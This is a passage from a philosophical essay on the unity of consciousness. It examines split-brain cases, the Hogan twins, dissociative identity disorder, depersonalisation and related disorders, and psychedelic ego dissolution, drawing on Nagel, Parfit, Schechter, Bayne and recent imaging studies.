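Most discussions of how many minds these patients have go back to *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness* (1971), in which Thomas Nagel considered five answers. In two of them, only the left hemisphere has a mind, and the right is either an automaton or produces isolated conscious states that belong to no mind. In the other three, the patient has two minds, one mind with oddly disconnected contents, or one mind ordinarily and a second that appears during experiments.

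Nagel found something wrong with all of these answers. The right hemisphere's behaviour is too intelligent and organised for either of the answers that deny it a mind. Two minds are hard to reconcile with how well the patients' behaviour hangs together in daily life. We can't imagine being a single mind that saw TAX and ABLE but couldn't compare them. A test produces no new division in the brain, so it would be extraordinary if a second mind came into existence when the test began and vanished when it ended.

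Nagel concluded that no whole number of minds is right for a split-brain patient, because our idea of minds as countable doesn't fit the facts. Salisbury (2023), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective*, quotes Nagel's suspicion that "the ordinary, simple idea of a single person" may not survive. Nagel also suspected that the rest of us aren't so different from split-brain patients, and that our own unity is just a more effective kind of integration.

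The case against one disconnected mind is the weakest of these, because it relies on what we can imagine. If Schechter's reply to the inconceivability argument works, Nagel was too quick to dismiss the option that most resembles partial unity.

Salisbury defends partial unity and argues that counting minds is a tool for making sense of someone. An experimenter who wants to predict what the left hand will write may do better to count two, and a friend may do better to count one. On this view, there is no further fact about which count is correct. Schechter worries that people can't stay neutral about the number. We tend to think of any experience as somebody's, so someone who declines to count will still assume one mind or two without saying so. People may well think this way, but that doesn't show that there is a correct number of minds.

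### Parfit on why the number may not matter

The British philosopher Derek Parfit agreed with Nagel that the question has no answer. Polcyn notes in *Split Brains* that Parfit thought we could describe split-brain cases properly only by adopting a particular view of what a person is. On this view, a person's existence consists only in a brain, a body and a series of connected mental events. Once we know how the experiences are connected, asking how many persons there are is just asking what to call them.

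Parfit imagined taking a physics exam with a mind that could divide at will. For ten minutes, each hemisphere works on the problem in its own way, unaware of what the other is thinking, and then they rejoin. During those minutes there are two separate streams of consciousness, but it seems wrong to say that two people were born and died. If one person can have both streams, we can't explain why certain thoughts are unified by saying that the same person has them.

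In Parfit's more famous case, surgeons transplant each half of your brain into a new body, and both of the people who wake up remember your life and share your character. They are two people, so you can't be identical to both, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. But if only one transplant had worked, most people would say that you had survived. It would be strange if a second success were as bad for you as death. Parfit concluded that when we care about surviving, what matters is that someone in the future is psychologically connected to us in the right way, even if that person isn't identical to us. More than one future person can be connected to us in this way.

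Speaks (2006) observes in *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness* that if we explain persons in terms of minds, Nagel's result threatens to make us sceptical about persons too. Parfit would find this less alarming than most people do. Split-brain surgery gives the transplant argument only limited support, because real patients keep one body and one brainstem, and their hemispheres still share one life. These patients give us reason to think that a unified consciousness can divide, but the rest of the argument depends on our reactions to surgery that nobody can perform.

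### Two minds and one person

Schechter's 2018 book begins with three claims that can't all be true: a split-brain patient has two minds, a split-brain patient is one person, and every person has exactly one mind. Most philosophers have rejected one of the first two, but Schechter accepts both and rejects the third.

Schechter's argument for two minds depends on how mental states affect one another. If you believe that the shops close at five and notice that it is ten to five, the two thoughts can combine directly and make you leave for the shops. In the TAXABLE test, by contrast, the patient can say "tax" only after the left hand has written it and the eyes have seen the paper. Schechter argues that the thinkers associated with the right and left hemispheres, which she calls R and L, mostly influence each other in this indirect way, and that the remaining direct links are too slight to make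 them one thinker. She also doubts that emotion depends only on deep structures, so R and L could each have their own fear.

She doesn't claim this is true of everyone who has had the operation. She thinks it holds for at least four patients, including L.B. and J.W., and probably a fifth, but she leaves out the patient N.G. The two patients Pinto studied, who could answer with either hand or aloud, would also be poor candidates if cueing doesn't explain their results.

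The obvious objection to the claim that a split brain contains two thinkers is that the patients don't describe themselves that way. In a post on the Brains Blog, Schechter stresses that they go on saying "I" about everything they do. When the left hand does something unexpected, the patient may say "I didn't mean to do that", but never "She did it". Patients are very consistent about this, although one of the earliest briefly spoke of herself in the third person after surgery. If there are two thinkers, it is odd that neither seems to have noticed the other.

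Schechter explains this by the fact that R and L share a body. You tell yourself apart from other people partly because you feel one body from the inside and move it directly. R and L both feel and move the same one, so neither has the usual basis for thinking "that was someone else". Many people have told Schechter that they would surely notice a second thinker. In the comments on the post, she asks how far out of control your behaviour would have to be before you drew that conclusion. People who quit a drug and relapse several times in a day wonder what is wrong with them, not whether another mind is using their hands. Split-brain patients can also attribute their odd behaviour to years of seizures and a brain operation.

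This shows convincingly that two thinkers *could* both say "I" as patients do. It also means that patients' use of "I" is little help in counting minds, because a single mind would talk the same way.

Schechter then uses the same fact to argue that R and L are parts of one person, even though each has a mind. She thinks that being a person requires being able to see yourself as someone whom others think about and judge. R can't feel shy in front of L, any more than you can feel shy in front of your left hand. R and L can't make promises to each other or resent each other. They can relate to other people only together, as one member of society.

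The argument makes personhood depend on what R and L can do, and abilities can change. Schechter allows that R and L might work out from theory that there are two of them. The philosopher Luke Roelofs asked in a comment what would happen if a patient read all this and began looking for a companion's influence in the movements of one hand. It would be strange if reading a book could turn one person into two. Schechter can reply that a belief acquired from a book isn't the immediate sense of self and other that she has in mind, but how much of that sense someone could acquire later is an empirical question.

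### What counts as a subject

The Unity Thesis says that all of a *subject's* experiences are unified, so whether a split-brain case refutes it depends on what counts as a subject. Suppose Schechter is right about TAXABLE. Bayne counts subjects by counting human organisms. There is one organism here, with two experiences that are not unified, so on his count the case refutes the thesis. Counting persons gives the same result, since Schechter thinks there is only one. But if subjects are thinkers, there are two. R sees TAX with one fear, L sees ABLE with another, and each has a unified experience, so the case does not refute the thesis.

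But if the main reason for counting two subjects is that there are two unified sets of experiences, this version of the thesis is true by definition. Schechter partly avoids this by also arguing that R and L are separate agents with their own intentions. Bayne's version could be false, and he relies on the switch model to defend it.

### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are the opposite case, two people with connected brains. They share part of their skulls, and a bridge of tissue links their thalami, deep structures that relay most sensory signals to the cortex. Their family has described one girl reacting to what the other tastes or sees. Salisbury discusses them as a possible case of shared sensation.

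Nobody doubts that the twins are two people. They are also two by Schechter's test, because each has a body of her own, however close her sister's is, and can treat her sister as someone else. So connected brains alone don't make two people one. R and L may still be one person even though their hemispheres are less connected than most people's, because they share everything else.

If Krista drinks juice and Tatiana tastes it, they may share one taste, or each may have her own similar taste. A single shared taste would show that an experience can have two subjects, which would undermine both Bayne's way of counting experiences and Schechter's reason for rejecting partial unity in split-brain patients. A shared taste might also be unified with Krista's private thoughts and with Tatiana's, although no one has both sets of thoughts together.

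The published evidence can't support so ambitious a claim. Most of it is striking anecdotes from relatives, doctors and journalists, and there is very little controlled research. A useful experiment would show one twin a random series of pictures, while the other could not see, hear or feel anything that might give the answer away, and count how many the other could name. That would establish what information crosses the bridge between their brains. But it wouldn't show whether the twins shared a single experience, because two matching experiences would produce the same answers.

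## Dissociative identity disorder and what it divides

A person with dissociative identity disorder has one body and a connected brain, but reports being several people. Nobody has found anything in the brains of people with the disorder comparable to the surgical cut in split-brain patients or the bridge that scans show between the Hogan twins' brains.

The diagnosis, once called multiple personality disorder, requires two or more distinct identity states and memory gaps beyond ordinary forgetting. According to *Unraveling the Layers*, a 2024 review, the symptoms must also cause distress or impairment, and must not result from drugs, another illness, or a cultural or religious practice. *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* (Bachrach and Huntjens, 2025) puts the prevalence at 1.5 per cent of American adults in any year and about 5 per cent of people in psychiatric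 settings, though estimates vary widely.

Patients describe two kinds of division. In the more familiar kind, identity states take turns. Bayne's *Anosognosia, Schizophrenia, and Multiplicity*, a chapter of his 2010 book, recounts a case from 1791 in which a young German woman would suddenly take on the manners of a French lady. In her French state she remembered everything from earlier French states, but in her German state she knew nothing about them. In the other kind, identity states seem to be present together, with one watching while another acts.

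Only the second kind could refute the Unity Thesis, because identities that merely alternate may divide a person's experience only over time.

### Where the identities come from

On the trauma account, a child who can't escape severe abuse copes by mentally detaching from it. In one version, the personality then divides into parts, some of which remember the abuse while others are unaware of it and carry on with daily life. The main evidence is that dissociation is associated with trauma, especially early or repeated trauma, a link that *Psychedelic iatrogenic structural dissociation* (2025) calls strong. But patients usually report their childhoods years later, and Bachrach and Huntjens point out that nobody has followed people over time to see how the disorder develops.

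On the sociocognitive account, people with real and often serious problems come to believe they consist of several selves. They get the idea from films, books, the wider culture, or therapists who treat changes of mood as different identities. In *Speaking for our selves*, Humphrey and Dennett (1989) tell a partly reconstructed story of how this could happen. A doctor who already has four such patients hypnotises a fifth and asks the part of her that "hasn't yet come forward" to make herself known. The woman, until then very proper, gives him a flirtatious smile and introduces herself as Sally.

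The history of the diagnosis fits this account fairly well. Bayne's chapter reports no more than 54 cases between 1900 and 1970, whereas Humphrey and Dennett counted 4,000 by the time they wrote. Trauma theorists can plausibly say that doctors had been missing the disorder, but this explains the rise in patients more easily than the rise in identities per patient. Patients in the nineteenth century normally had two identities, while a survey from the 1980s put the median at eleven.

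The two accounts have moved closer together. Trauma theorists now accept that family relationships and lack of support matter too, and sociocognitive theorists accept that many patients may have suffered trauma but don't assume that the trauma caused the identities.

Brain imaging has not settled the dispute. In 2012, Simone Reinders and colleagues scanned eleven patients in two identity states while they listened to accounts of neutral and traumatic memories. They also scanned eighteen healthy people asked to act out two such states, ten of whom were especially prone to fantasy. The patients' brain activity and bodily responses differed between states in ways that neither group of simulators reproduced.

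This is good evidence that patients are not just acting, but the sociocognitive account is compatible with that. On that account, patients sincerely believe in their identities, whereas the volunteers knew they were playing a part. The volunteers also lacked the patients' psychiatric history, so people with post-traumatic stress disorder who simulated the identities would make a better comparison.

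Later claims to have found a biological marker have similar problems. Patients tend to have a smaller hippocampus and less cortex than healthy people, but *Diagnostic difficulty in an adolescent with dissociative identity disorder* (2025) notes that this may also be true of people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Bachrach and Huntjens criticise a claimed marker for amnesia because the researchers measured amnesia with questionnaires, not memory tests. They also cite a review of 33 articles that could not trace dissociation to a few distinctive brain regions. By contrast, *Electroconvulsive therapy in an adolescent with dissociative identity disorder and depression*, a case report from April 2026, maintains that the evidence consistently supports the trauma model.

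### Reacting to another identity's memories

The division might be deep whatever its origin. If each identity had its own memories, which the others could not access, there would be some reason to think of them as separate minds.

Early experiments suggested that one identity's memories are not sealed off from another's. When patients learned one list of words in one identity and a second list in another, words from the first list turned up in the second identity's recall. But word lists have little personal meaning, and those who thought the amnesia was real replied that it mainly affects memories of a person's own life. Two case studies supported them. In one, the patient's usual identity reported no abuse, while a nine-year-old identity reported the abuse but no recent events.

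A person who doesn't report a memory may still have it. Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, looked for signs of recognition that don't depend on what people say. They recruited eleven women with the disorder. Each chose one identity that remembered a traumatic past and another that did not. Both identities answered questions about themselves, such as their best friend's name and their favourite food. The second identity also tried to answer for the first, to check that it didn't know the answers. One patient found switching too strenuous and another did not report amnesia for the answers, which left nine.

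Two weeks later, each patient took the main test in the amnesic identity. She memorised three target words, for example "pancakes", "painting" and "Queen". Words then appeared one at a time, and she had to press "yes" for a target and "no" for anything else, within 0.8 seconds. Most of the other words meant nothing to her. A few were answers the amnesic identity had given on the questionnaire, and a few were the other identity's answers.

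The question "Do you recognize this word?" stayed on the screen throughout the test. If your favourite food appears and isn't a target, the correct response is "no", but you do recognise it, and overcoming that conflict slows you slightly. So if the amnesic identity really knew nothing of the other identity's answers, she should reject them as quickly as irrelevant words, which cause no such conflict.

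The researchers gave the same test to 27 healthy women, for whom the "other identity" words were also irrelevant. They also tested 23 amateur actors who had invented two identities and practised switching between them. They told the actors to hide their knowledge of one identity's answers by responding to those answers at the same speed as to irrelevant words. The table shows mean reaction times in milliseconds.

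| Group | Irrelevant words | Other identity's words | Tested identity's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 461 | 487 | 491 |
| Healthy controls | 449 | 452 | 480 |
| Simulators | 471 | 497 | 525 |

The controls slowed down only for words from their own lives. The patients slowed down for the other identity's words almost as much as for their own, although they had rated the other identity's words as having little to do with them. Some of the information they said they lacked evidently affected their behavior.

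The simulators knew the words and tried to hide it but still slowed down, which suggests that people can't easily suppress the slowing at will. A patient who was pretending to have amnesia would therefore probably have shown the same 26-millisecond delay as one who sincerely believed she had it. The test detects knowledge, but it can't distinguish lying from being mistaken about one's own memory.

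The study had only nine patients, so the result is less secure than the table suggests. The delay for the other identity's words was statistically significant, but the slightly larger delay for the patients' own words was not, because it varied more between patients.

A memory can also influence behaviour when the person can't recall it, and the amnesia is usually defined in terms of recall. Huntjens and colleagues replied that unconscious knowledge should at least have made the other identity's words seem familiar, and so more relevant, when patients rated them. This isn't very convincing, because patients did rate those words a little higher than irrelevant ones, 3.7 against 2.6 on a nine-point scale, and a study of nine people could easily miss a real difference of that size. The experiment is strong evidence against sealed memory stores, but weaker evidence against a genuine difficulty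 in recalling. The researchers proposed that the diagnostic criteria should describe the amnesia as something patients experience.

### Recognising what one cannot recall

Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, tested recall and conscious recognition directly. Nineteen patients from an Australian hospital programme took part, and the analyses included twelve in the first study and fourteen in the second. Most of the others were excluded because they could not switch identities when asked or because a third identity interfered.

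In the first study, patients in one identity listened to a short story, repeating each sentence as if it were happening to them, then switched identity and did the same with a different story. One story was about browsing the internet at home and the other about feeding ducks in a park. In the second study, patients performed actions instead of imagining them. For example, one identity hid a phone by a pot plant and drew coloured shapes, and the other traced a dog and filled cups with water. The researchers then tested the first identity on the material from both identities.

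They compared the patients with actors feigning amnesia, people who had received only the first story and set of tasks, and people who had received both. The table shows how much of the second identity's material, or its equivalent, each group recalled without help and how much they recognised when they saw it described.

| Group | Story recalled | Story recognised | Tasks recalled | Tasks recognised |
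|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8% | 35% | 13% | 38% |
| Simulators | 0% | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| People given one set | 0% | 2% | 3% | 10% |
| People given both sets | 56% | 88% | 77% | 95% |

The patients looked amnesic on recall, where their scores did not differ reliably from those of the simulators or of people who had never come across the material. On recognition, they did much better than both groups. They accepted no more than 4 per cent of sentences about things that hadn't happened, so they weren't guessing.

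Even so, the patients recognised less than half as much as people who had received both sets, and they were also worse at recalling what the tested identity itself had done. The averages may also hide large differences between patients. In the second study, recognition scores were so spread out that some patients must have recognised most of the other identity's tasks and others very few.

The simulators denied almost everything, as people might if they thought that amnesia had to be complete. The researcher who tested everyone did not know who was simulating and found the simulators' amnesia about as convincing as the patients', but the scores distinguished the two groups. Someone who understood the disorder better could have feigned partial recognition, so the result doesn't rule out pretence, but it makes simple pretence an unlikely explanation for the patients as a group.

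Marsh and colleagues favour Huntjens's earlier explanation that the problem comes from patients' beliefs about their memory. Someone who is convinced that an event happened to somebody else may never search for the memory, or may retrieve it but not accept it as their own. This would explain why patients did better at recognition than at recall, because a recognition test presents the memory and they do not need to search for it. It is less clear why patients still rejected more than half of the true sentences. They may have disowned those memories, or they may not have had access to them. Nobody had measured the patients' beliefs to see whether they predicted the scores.

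If the explanation is right, people with dissociative identity disorder no longer assume that all their first-person thoughts are about one individual, which is the assumption on which Rosenthal bases the sense of unity, and this affects which memories they look for. They feel divided but share more between identities than they realise. This is almost the reverse of the split-brain patient DDC, who felt that he saw a whole scene but couldn't compare its two halves.

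Treatment based on this idea has had some early success. Schema therapy accepts that patients experience separate identities, but explains them as extreme versions of the emotional states that everyone moves between. Bachrach and Huntjens report that six of eight patients no longer met the criteria for the disorder afterwards. Huntjens also worked on the memory experiments, and the trial was too small, and lacked the comparison group needed, to show that the division was never deep.

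### Several spokesmen for one mind

Humphrey and Dennett wrote about the disorder after meeting patients and therapists at a conference in Chicago in 1988. They had already concluded that a self is something like a centre of narrative gravity, so the idea of several selves in one body didn't seem absurd to them.

Humphrey and Dennett compare a person to a country. Nobody in Washington embodies everything that America thinks and does, but the president speaks for the whole because other countries need somebody to deal with. Likewise, they argue, a brain has no inner ruler, but social life requires a spokesman, which they call the "Head of Mind". On their account, a child tries out several versions of who she is, with a good deal of help from her parents and others, and usually one version wins. If abuse leaves her with versions too different to reconcile, none stays in charge for long, and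 each plays down the memories that don't suit it.

On this view, it doesn't matter who suggested the identities. A patient called Frances told Humphrey and Dennett that her father had given her a new Jewish name each time he raped her, as part of a game of "Nazis and Jews", and that her identities had taken these names. They argue that if a therapist had later offered her the same way of making sense of herself, she would have been just as multiple. This seems right about the selves, if selves are stories, but it doesn't show that the past events a therapist and patient may construct to explain them really happened. Bachrach and Huntjens warn that suggestive therapy can produce false memories of abuse along with true ones.

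Humphrey and Dennett acknowledged that they had little evidence. Selves exist largely for dealing with other people, so friends and colleagues should have noticed a patient's several selves before any therapist did, but there was little sign that they had. When one patient switched three times in half an hour, Humphrey and Dennett found themselves politely addressing her as a man, a woman and a child.

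They concluded that many patients are "genuinely split", on the same grounds that justify assigning one self to anybody else. But one of their tests was that an identity's access to another's memories should be as indirect as one person's access to another's mind. The later experiments suggest that patients do not meet this test. Healthy controls ignored words that had nothing to do with them, whereas patients reacted to the other identity's words much as they did to their own.

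A weaker version of the view can still be defended, because several life stories can draw on the same memories. A patient could then have several selves in Dennett's sense and still have one stream of consciousness.

### Separate centres of awareness

The philosopher Stephen Braude, in *First Person Plural*, argues for a much deeper division. He thinks that identities have their own streams of consciousness, which can run at the same time, although a single underlying self makes them all possible. Bayne's chapter separates Braude's case into four arguments.

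Braude's first argument is that identities have their own goals, memories and body images, and insist that they are different people. Bayne compares patients to a woman who knows her husband is having an affair but mostly manages to believe she is happily married. She has two conceptions of herself, but nobody concludes that she is two people. He thinks patients are deceived about themselves in the same way, only far more thoroughly, and borrows the phrase "delusion of separateness" for this. Some identities try to kill others, apparently without realizing that they would die too.

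Braude also describes seeing two identities fight for control, with the expressions of each passing quickly over the patient's face. Bayne answers that anyone trying not to show anger can look like this. He adds that, as far as he knows, patients' movements stay coordinated, unlike those of people whose hand acts against their wishes. His point about faces is persuasive, but the one about movement relies on a lack of contrary reports. Nobody seems to have asked two identities that claim to be present together to do separate tasks at the same time, which is how researchers found the clearest signs of division in split-brain patients.

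The third argument is that identities can pass a pain from one to another when it becomes unbearable. This is hard to understand literally, because people can cause each other pain but can't transfer their own. Bayne suggests that the patient moves into a state of mind that copes with the pain better, much as a teacher takes on a different character when entering a classroom. This explanation involves only one person who changes, whereas Braude's requires two subjects.

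The best evidence for simultaneous streams of consciousness comes from patients whose identities report watching one another. Doris Fischer, whom the psychologist W. F. Prince described in 1915–16, had an identity called Sleeping Margaret, who said that she and two others used to watch Real Doris, "each with thoughts of her own". Sleeping Margaret also claimed to see jealous thoughts pass through the mind of another identity, Sick Doris.

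Perhaps Sleeping Margaret had no such access and made up the thoughts she reported. Or perhaps the jealous thoughts were real but belonged to the same stream of consciousness as her own, and Doris assigned them to another self because they didn't fit the character she was at the time. We already accept that people with schizophrenia who report someone else's thoughts in their heads are misattributing their own. In a 1990 study of 102 patients with dissociative identity disorder, 65 per cent reported thoughts that they attributed to others.

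Bayne's second explanation has a clear advantage. It accounts for how Sleeping Margaret could be aware of the jealousy at all, whereas Braude has to explain how the subject of one stream can observe another and know whose it is. This doesn't show that Braude is wrong, but the testimony isn't evidence for his view either. It all comes from one narrator at a time, so it can't establish whether another stream was running while she spoke.

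### The hidden observer

A therapist can also help to create a second observer. In a case that Bayne quotes, the French psychologist Pierre Janet asked his patient Lucie whether she heard him, and she wrote "No". He pointed out that she must have heard him to answer, and asked whether someone else had. She agreed that it was "someone other than Lucie". He proposed giving this person a name and she refused, but he said that a name would be more convenient, and she became Adrienne. The transcript reads more as if Janet created Adrienne through suggestion, though Braude thinks that he discovered her.

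Hypnosis allows researchers to study this process in people who don't have the disorder. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Ernest Hilgard told highly hypnotisable volunteers that they would feel no pain when they put their arms in ice water. Many reported little pain. He then told them that a hidden part of them might know more, and when he called on that part, some reported much stronger pain. Hilgard named this part the "hidden observer". According to Cosmic Pancakes' blog post *What Is Hypnosis?*, he held that it had access to the separated experience all along, although the person could not reach that experience until the hypnotist made it available.

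If so, an ordinary person could be in pain and not in pain at once, which looks like two streams of consciousness. The psychologist Nicholas Spanos thought the instructions had created the observer. In 1980, he and Erin Hewitt told one group, as usual, that the hidden part was more aware of what was going on, and told another group that it was less aware. The first group's hidden observers reported more pain than the volunteers had openly reported, and the second group's reported less.

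A witness who had been there all along should have said the same thing in both groups. The result is strong evidence that the hypnotist's expectations shape the hidden reports, and it removes the main reason to think that Hilgard had uncovered an existing division. It does not show that the volunteers were lying. Suggestion can change what people feel, as it may do in the rubber hand illusion, so some volunteers may really have felt more or less pain when they attended to it as the "hidden part" of themselves. A single stream of consciousness whose contents changed with the instructions would be enough to explain this.

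It also doesn't exclude the possibility that suggestion sometimes produces a real second stream, though there is some evidence against this. Before Hilgard, researchers were impressed by hypnotised people who seemed to carry on two trains of thought at once. But Braude's own essay *The Conceptual Unity of Dissociation* credits Ramona Messerschmidt with making clear in 1927 that such divisions were less independent than they appeared. She had people do one task openly and another, by hypnotic suggestion, outside their awareness, and found that the two tasks interfered with each other. We would expect this if a single person were trying to do two things at once, though it doesn't prove that there was only one stream, since two streams in one brain might also compete for the same resources.

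## When the sense of self weakens or disappears

People with dissociative identity disorder report several selves in one body, while other people report losing their sense of self. Their thoughts, a limb or their whole experience may stop seeming to be theirs, and some say that for a while they were conscious without being anyone. If the brain's self-model unifies a person's experiences, those experiences should stop being unified when the model fails. If every experience involves a minimal self, as Zahavi holds, reports of experience without any self must be mistaken or must mean something weaker than they seem to.

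A person can lose some parts of self-awareness and keep others. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan*, a review of research on how people experience their bodies, treats the self as a system of components that constantly influence one another. Day and Zahavi (2026), in *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, discuss the philosopher Raphaël Millière's more precise list of six forms of self-consciousness. People can think of themselves as themselves, and they can experience a location, their bodies, their bodily actions, their mental states and their mental actions as their own.

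### Experiences, thoughts and limbs that no longer seem one's own

In depersonalisation, people feel detached from their own experience. They may say that they seem to be watching themselves from outside, or that they know they love their children but can't feel it. Brief episodes are common after a fright or a sleepless night, and one or two people in a hundred have symptoms persistent enough for a diagnosis. They still know who they are and what they are doing. They also know the change is in them and not in the world, so they say it is *as if* they were a robot.

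In depersonalisation, the feeling that normally accompanies having a body and emotions fades. In 2002, Mauricio Sierra and colleagues found that fifteen patients with chronic depersonalisation had weaker skin responses to unpleasant pictures than healthy people, so a muted bodily reaction may be part of the cause.

When a patient says "I watched myself talking", the simplest explanation is that there is one field of experience, in which everything is present but feels remote. The phrase can suggest two subjects, one who acts and one who observes, but the patient reports the talking and the watching together, and is usually upset by the gap between them.

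In thought insertion, a symptom of schizophrenia, people experience some of their thoughts as someone else's. The psychiatrist C. S. Mellor described a woman who would look out of the window, think that the garden looked nice, and then find the thoughts of the broadcaster Eamonn Andrews in her mind. "He treats my mind like a screen," she said. She had lost the sense that these thoughts were hers but still felt that they were occurring in her mind, which is why they seemed like an intrusion.

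Zahavi once suggested that such patients lose only the sense of producing the thought, but that can't be the whole explanation. Everyone has thoughts they didn't set out to produce, such as a tune stuck in their head, and hardly anyone attributes them to someone else. Either the sense of ownership fails too, or the patient adds a mistaken theory about where the thought came from. On both accounts, the woman could compare the thoughts she attributed to Andrews with her own thought about the garden, which she could hardly have done if the two had been as separate as TAX and ABLE seem to be in the clearest split-brain patients.

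Somatoparaphrenia usually follows a stroke in the right hemisphere that paralyses the left side of the body. Patients deny that their left arm is theirs and may say that it belongs to a relative or a doctor. In 2002, Gabriella Bottini and colleagues described a woman, F.B., who insisted that her left hand was her niece's. They blindfolded her and announced each touch before making it. She reported feeling nothing when they said they would touch her left hand, but she usually felt the touch when they said they would touch her niece's hand, although they touched the same hand both times.

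The philosophers Caleb Liang and Timothy Lane used this case against Rosenthal, who thinks a state is conscious because one has the thought that *I* am in it. They did so because F.B. seemed to have a conscious sensation of touch and assign it to somebody else. But she said that she felt the touch. She assigned only the hand to her niece, so her sense of being the one who feels was apparently intact.

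The trials on which she denied feeling anything are more puzzling. The touch may never have become conscious. It could instead have been conscious but cut off from speech, which would mean her experience was divided, but nothing about the case favours that explanation.

The feeling of owning a limb can also be separate from the feeling of controlling it. The stroke patient Metzinger described, whose hand choked her in her sleep, felt that the arm was hers but not that she was moving it. The feeling of ownership may depend on the angle from which a person sees the limb. In 2011, Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues reported that patients who disowned an arm when they looked down at it accepted it as their own when they saw it in a mirror.

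Ilie and Jaeggi (2025), in *The modular mind and psychiatry*, argue that such disorders show that the mind consists of many specialised systems. When the minimal self fails, they argue, people become aware of the output of these systems without the usual sense that it is theirs. This plausibly explains why an inserted thought can be coherent and still seem foreign. The explanation also rests on the assumption that the foreign outputs appear in the same awareness as everything else, so it gives no reason to think that phenomenal unity has failed.

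### Measuring ego dissolution

Drugs can disrupt many parts of self-awareness at once. The classic psychedelics, which include LSD, mescaline, DMT and the psilocybin in magic mushrooms, act mainly on one type of serotonin receptor. People who take high doses often report *ego dissolution*, a loss of the sense of self or of its boundary with the world. Millière (2017) notes in *Looking for the Self* that some anaesthetics and some drugs that act on an opioid receptor can have the same effect, so no single receptor can be responsible.

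*Ego-Dissolution and Psychedelics* (Nour, Evans and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Ego-Dissolution Inventory, now a widely used questionnaire. It has eight statements, including "I lost all sense of ego" and "I felt at one with the universe". People rate each from 0 (no more than usual) to 100 (completely), and the score is the average.

They tested it with an online survey, in which 691 people answered questions about 1,828 drug experiences. Of these, 1,043 involved psychedelics and the rest cocaine or alcohol. Scores rose with the dose of psychedelics (a correlation of 0.37), much less with the dose of cocaine (0.12), and not at all with the amount of alcohol. The survey also included eight statements about feeling unusually sure of oneself. Using both sets of answers, a computer program could tell psychedelic experiences from the others with over 85 per cent accuracy.

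The inventory therefore measures an effect that psychedelics have and that cocaine and alcohol mostly don't, but it is less clear what that effect is. Day and Zahavi object that none of the statements explains what "self" or "ego" means. Scores also correlated strongly (0.74) with a measure of feeling at one with one's surroundings, but two of the eight statements are about union with the universe or with other people, so part of the correlation comes from that overlap.

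Later work suggests that the inventory mixes different things. When researchers tested a German version in *Phenomenological assessment of psychedelics induced experiences*, only five of the eight statements clearly went together. Lynn, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validation of the ego dissolution scale*, gave 527 students a different questionnaire and found that the answers fell into two groups, one about losing the ego and one about feeling united with other people and the world. A person could presumably have either feeling without the other. According to *Group VR experiences can produce ego attenuation and connectedness comparable to psychedelics*, participants in a shared virtual-reality session without any drug averaged 40 on the inventory, similar to ratings after a moderate dose of LSD. Their scores may reflect how close they felt to the group more than any loss of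 self.

This feeling of unity is different from phenomenal unity, in which a person's experiences are joined to one another. Mary feels entirely separate from the protesters in front of her car, yet her experience of them is unified with her experience of the song. Someone who feels one with the protesters has an unusual experience of the relation between self and world, but this does not by itself show whether that person's experiences are unified.

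### What brain scans show

Most imaging studies of psychedelics scan people while they lie still and measure *functional connectivity*, which is how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together. Much of this work concerns the *default mode network*, a group of regions that tends to be active when people think about themselves or let their minds wander. *The entropic brain* describes an early experiment in which fifteen volunteers received psilocybin by injection. Blood flow fell in parts of this network and in several other areas, and did not increase anywhere. A second group of fifteen showed the same pattern with another scanning method. Older studies had found increased activity in frontal areas, and *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* suggests this may be because they averaged over much longer periods.

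Studies of ego dissolution have linked it to different changes in the brain. *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect* (Beneš, Páleníček and Horáček, 2025) covers 71 studies. In one, people who reported more ego dissolution on LSD had a greater increase in connectivity across the whole brain. In a psilocybin study, ego dissolution was associated with weaker connections between the medial temporal lobe and the cortex, and with less communication between the hemispheres. Another psilocybin study linked it to weaker coupling between the front and back of the default mode network.

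Coleman, Shinozuka and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of the Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex in Ego Dissolution* that people who reported more ego dissolution on LSD had stronger connections between part of the frontal lobes, the thalamus and a visual area. *Dissociable effects of LSD and MDMA on striato-cortical connectivity in healthy subjects* reports no significant correlation between connectivity and people's ratings of the drugs' effects.

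These findings could all be true, but the samples are too small to show it. *The Effects of Tryptamine Psychedelics in the Brain*, a 2021 meta-analysis, covered studies of 10 to 38 people, with a median of 20. Coleman and colleagues could use data from only 15 of their 20 participants, and the average rise in ego-dissolution ratings was smaller than its standard deviation, so some of the 15 probably noticed little change. When researchers compare many brain connections across so few people, chance can produce strong correlations. The studies also use different methods, and *Synergistic, multi-level understanding of psychedelics* found only the connectivity studies similar enough to combine.

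In *An international mega-analysis of psychedelic drug effects on brain circuit function*, Girn, Doss and colleagues (2026) pooled the original scans from eleven datasets, with 267 participants, and processed them all in the same way. The drugs strengthened the coupling between networks involved in abstract thought, including the default mode network, and networks for vision, touch and movement. This was clearest for LSD and psilocybin, which had almost identical effects. The ayahuasca results came from only nine people.

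Earlier studies had also reported that individual brain networks lose their internal cohesion under psychedelics. Girn and colleagues found only weak and patchy evidence of this. Their analysis compared drug with placebo, so it shows the general effects of psychedelics on the brain, but not which effects distinguish people who lose their sense of self from people who only see visual patterns.

Stoliker, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Psychedelics align brain activity with context*, looked for that difference. They gave psilocybin to 62 adults with no previous psychedelic experience and scanned them at rest, during guided meditation, while listening to music, and while watching a film of moving clouds. The separation between brain networks fell in every condition, mainly because connections within networks weakened, which fits poorly with the pooled analysis. The size of the drop was almost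 unrelated to how strong an experience people reported.

A measure that tracked changes from moment to moment did better. The researchers tested how accurately a program could identify which of the four conditions a person was in from their brain activity. It was more accurate for people who reported stronger mystical-type experiences (a correlation of 0.64), especially those who described a pleasant loss of boundaries. Stoliker and colleagues conclude that the felt boundary between self and world is "a construction actively maintained by neural activity".

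The correlation doesn't establish this idea, attractive as it is. Everyone had the four scans in the same order, so the program could have been detecting how the drug's effects changed over the session. The researchers doubt this because the pattern was already clear in the first scan, but the first scan can stand out only by comparison with the later ones.

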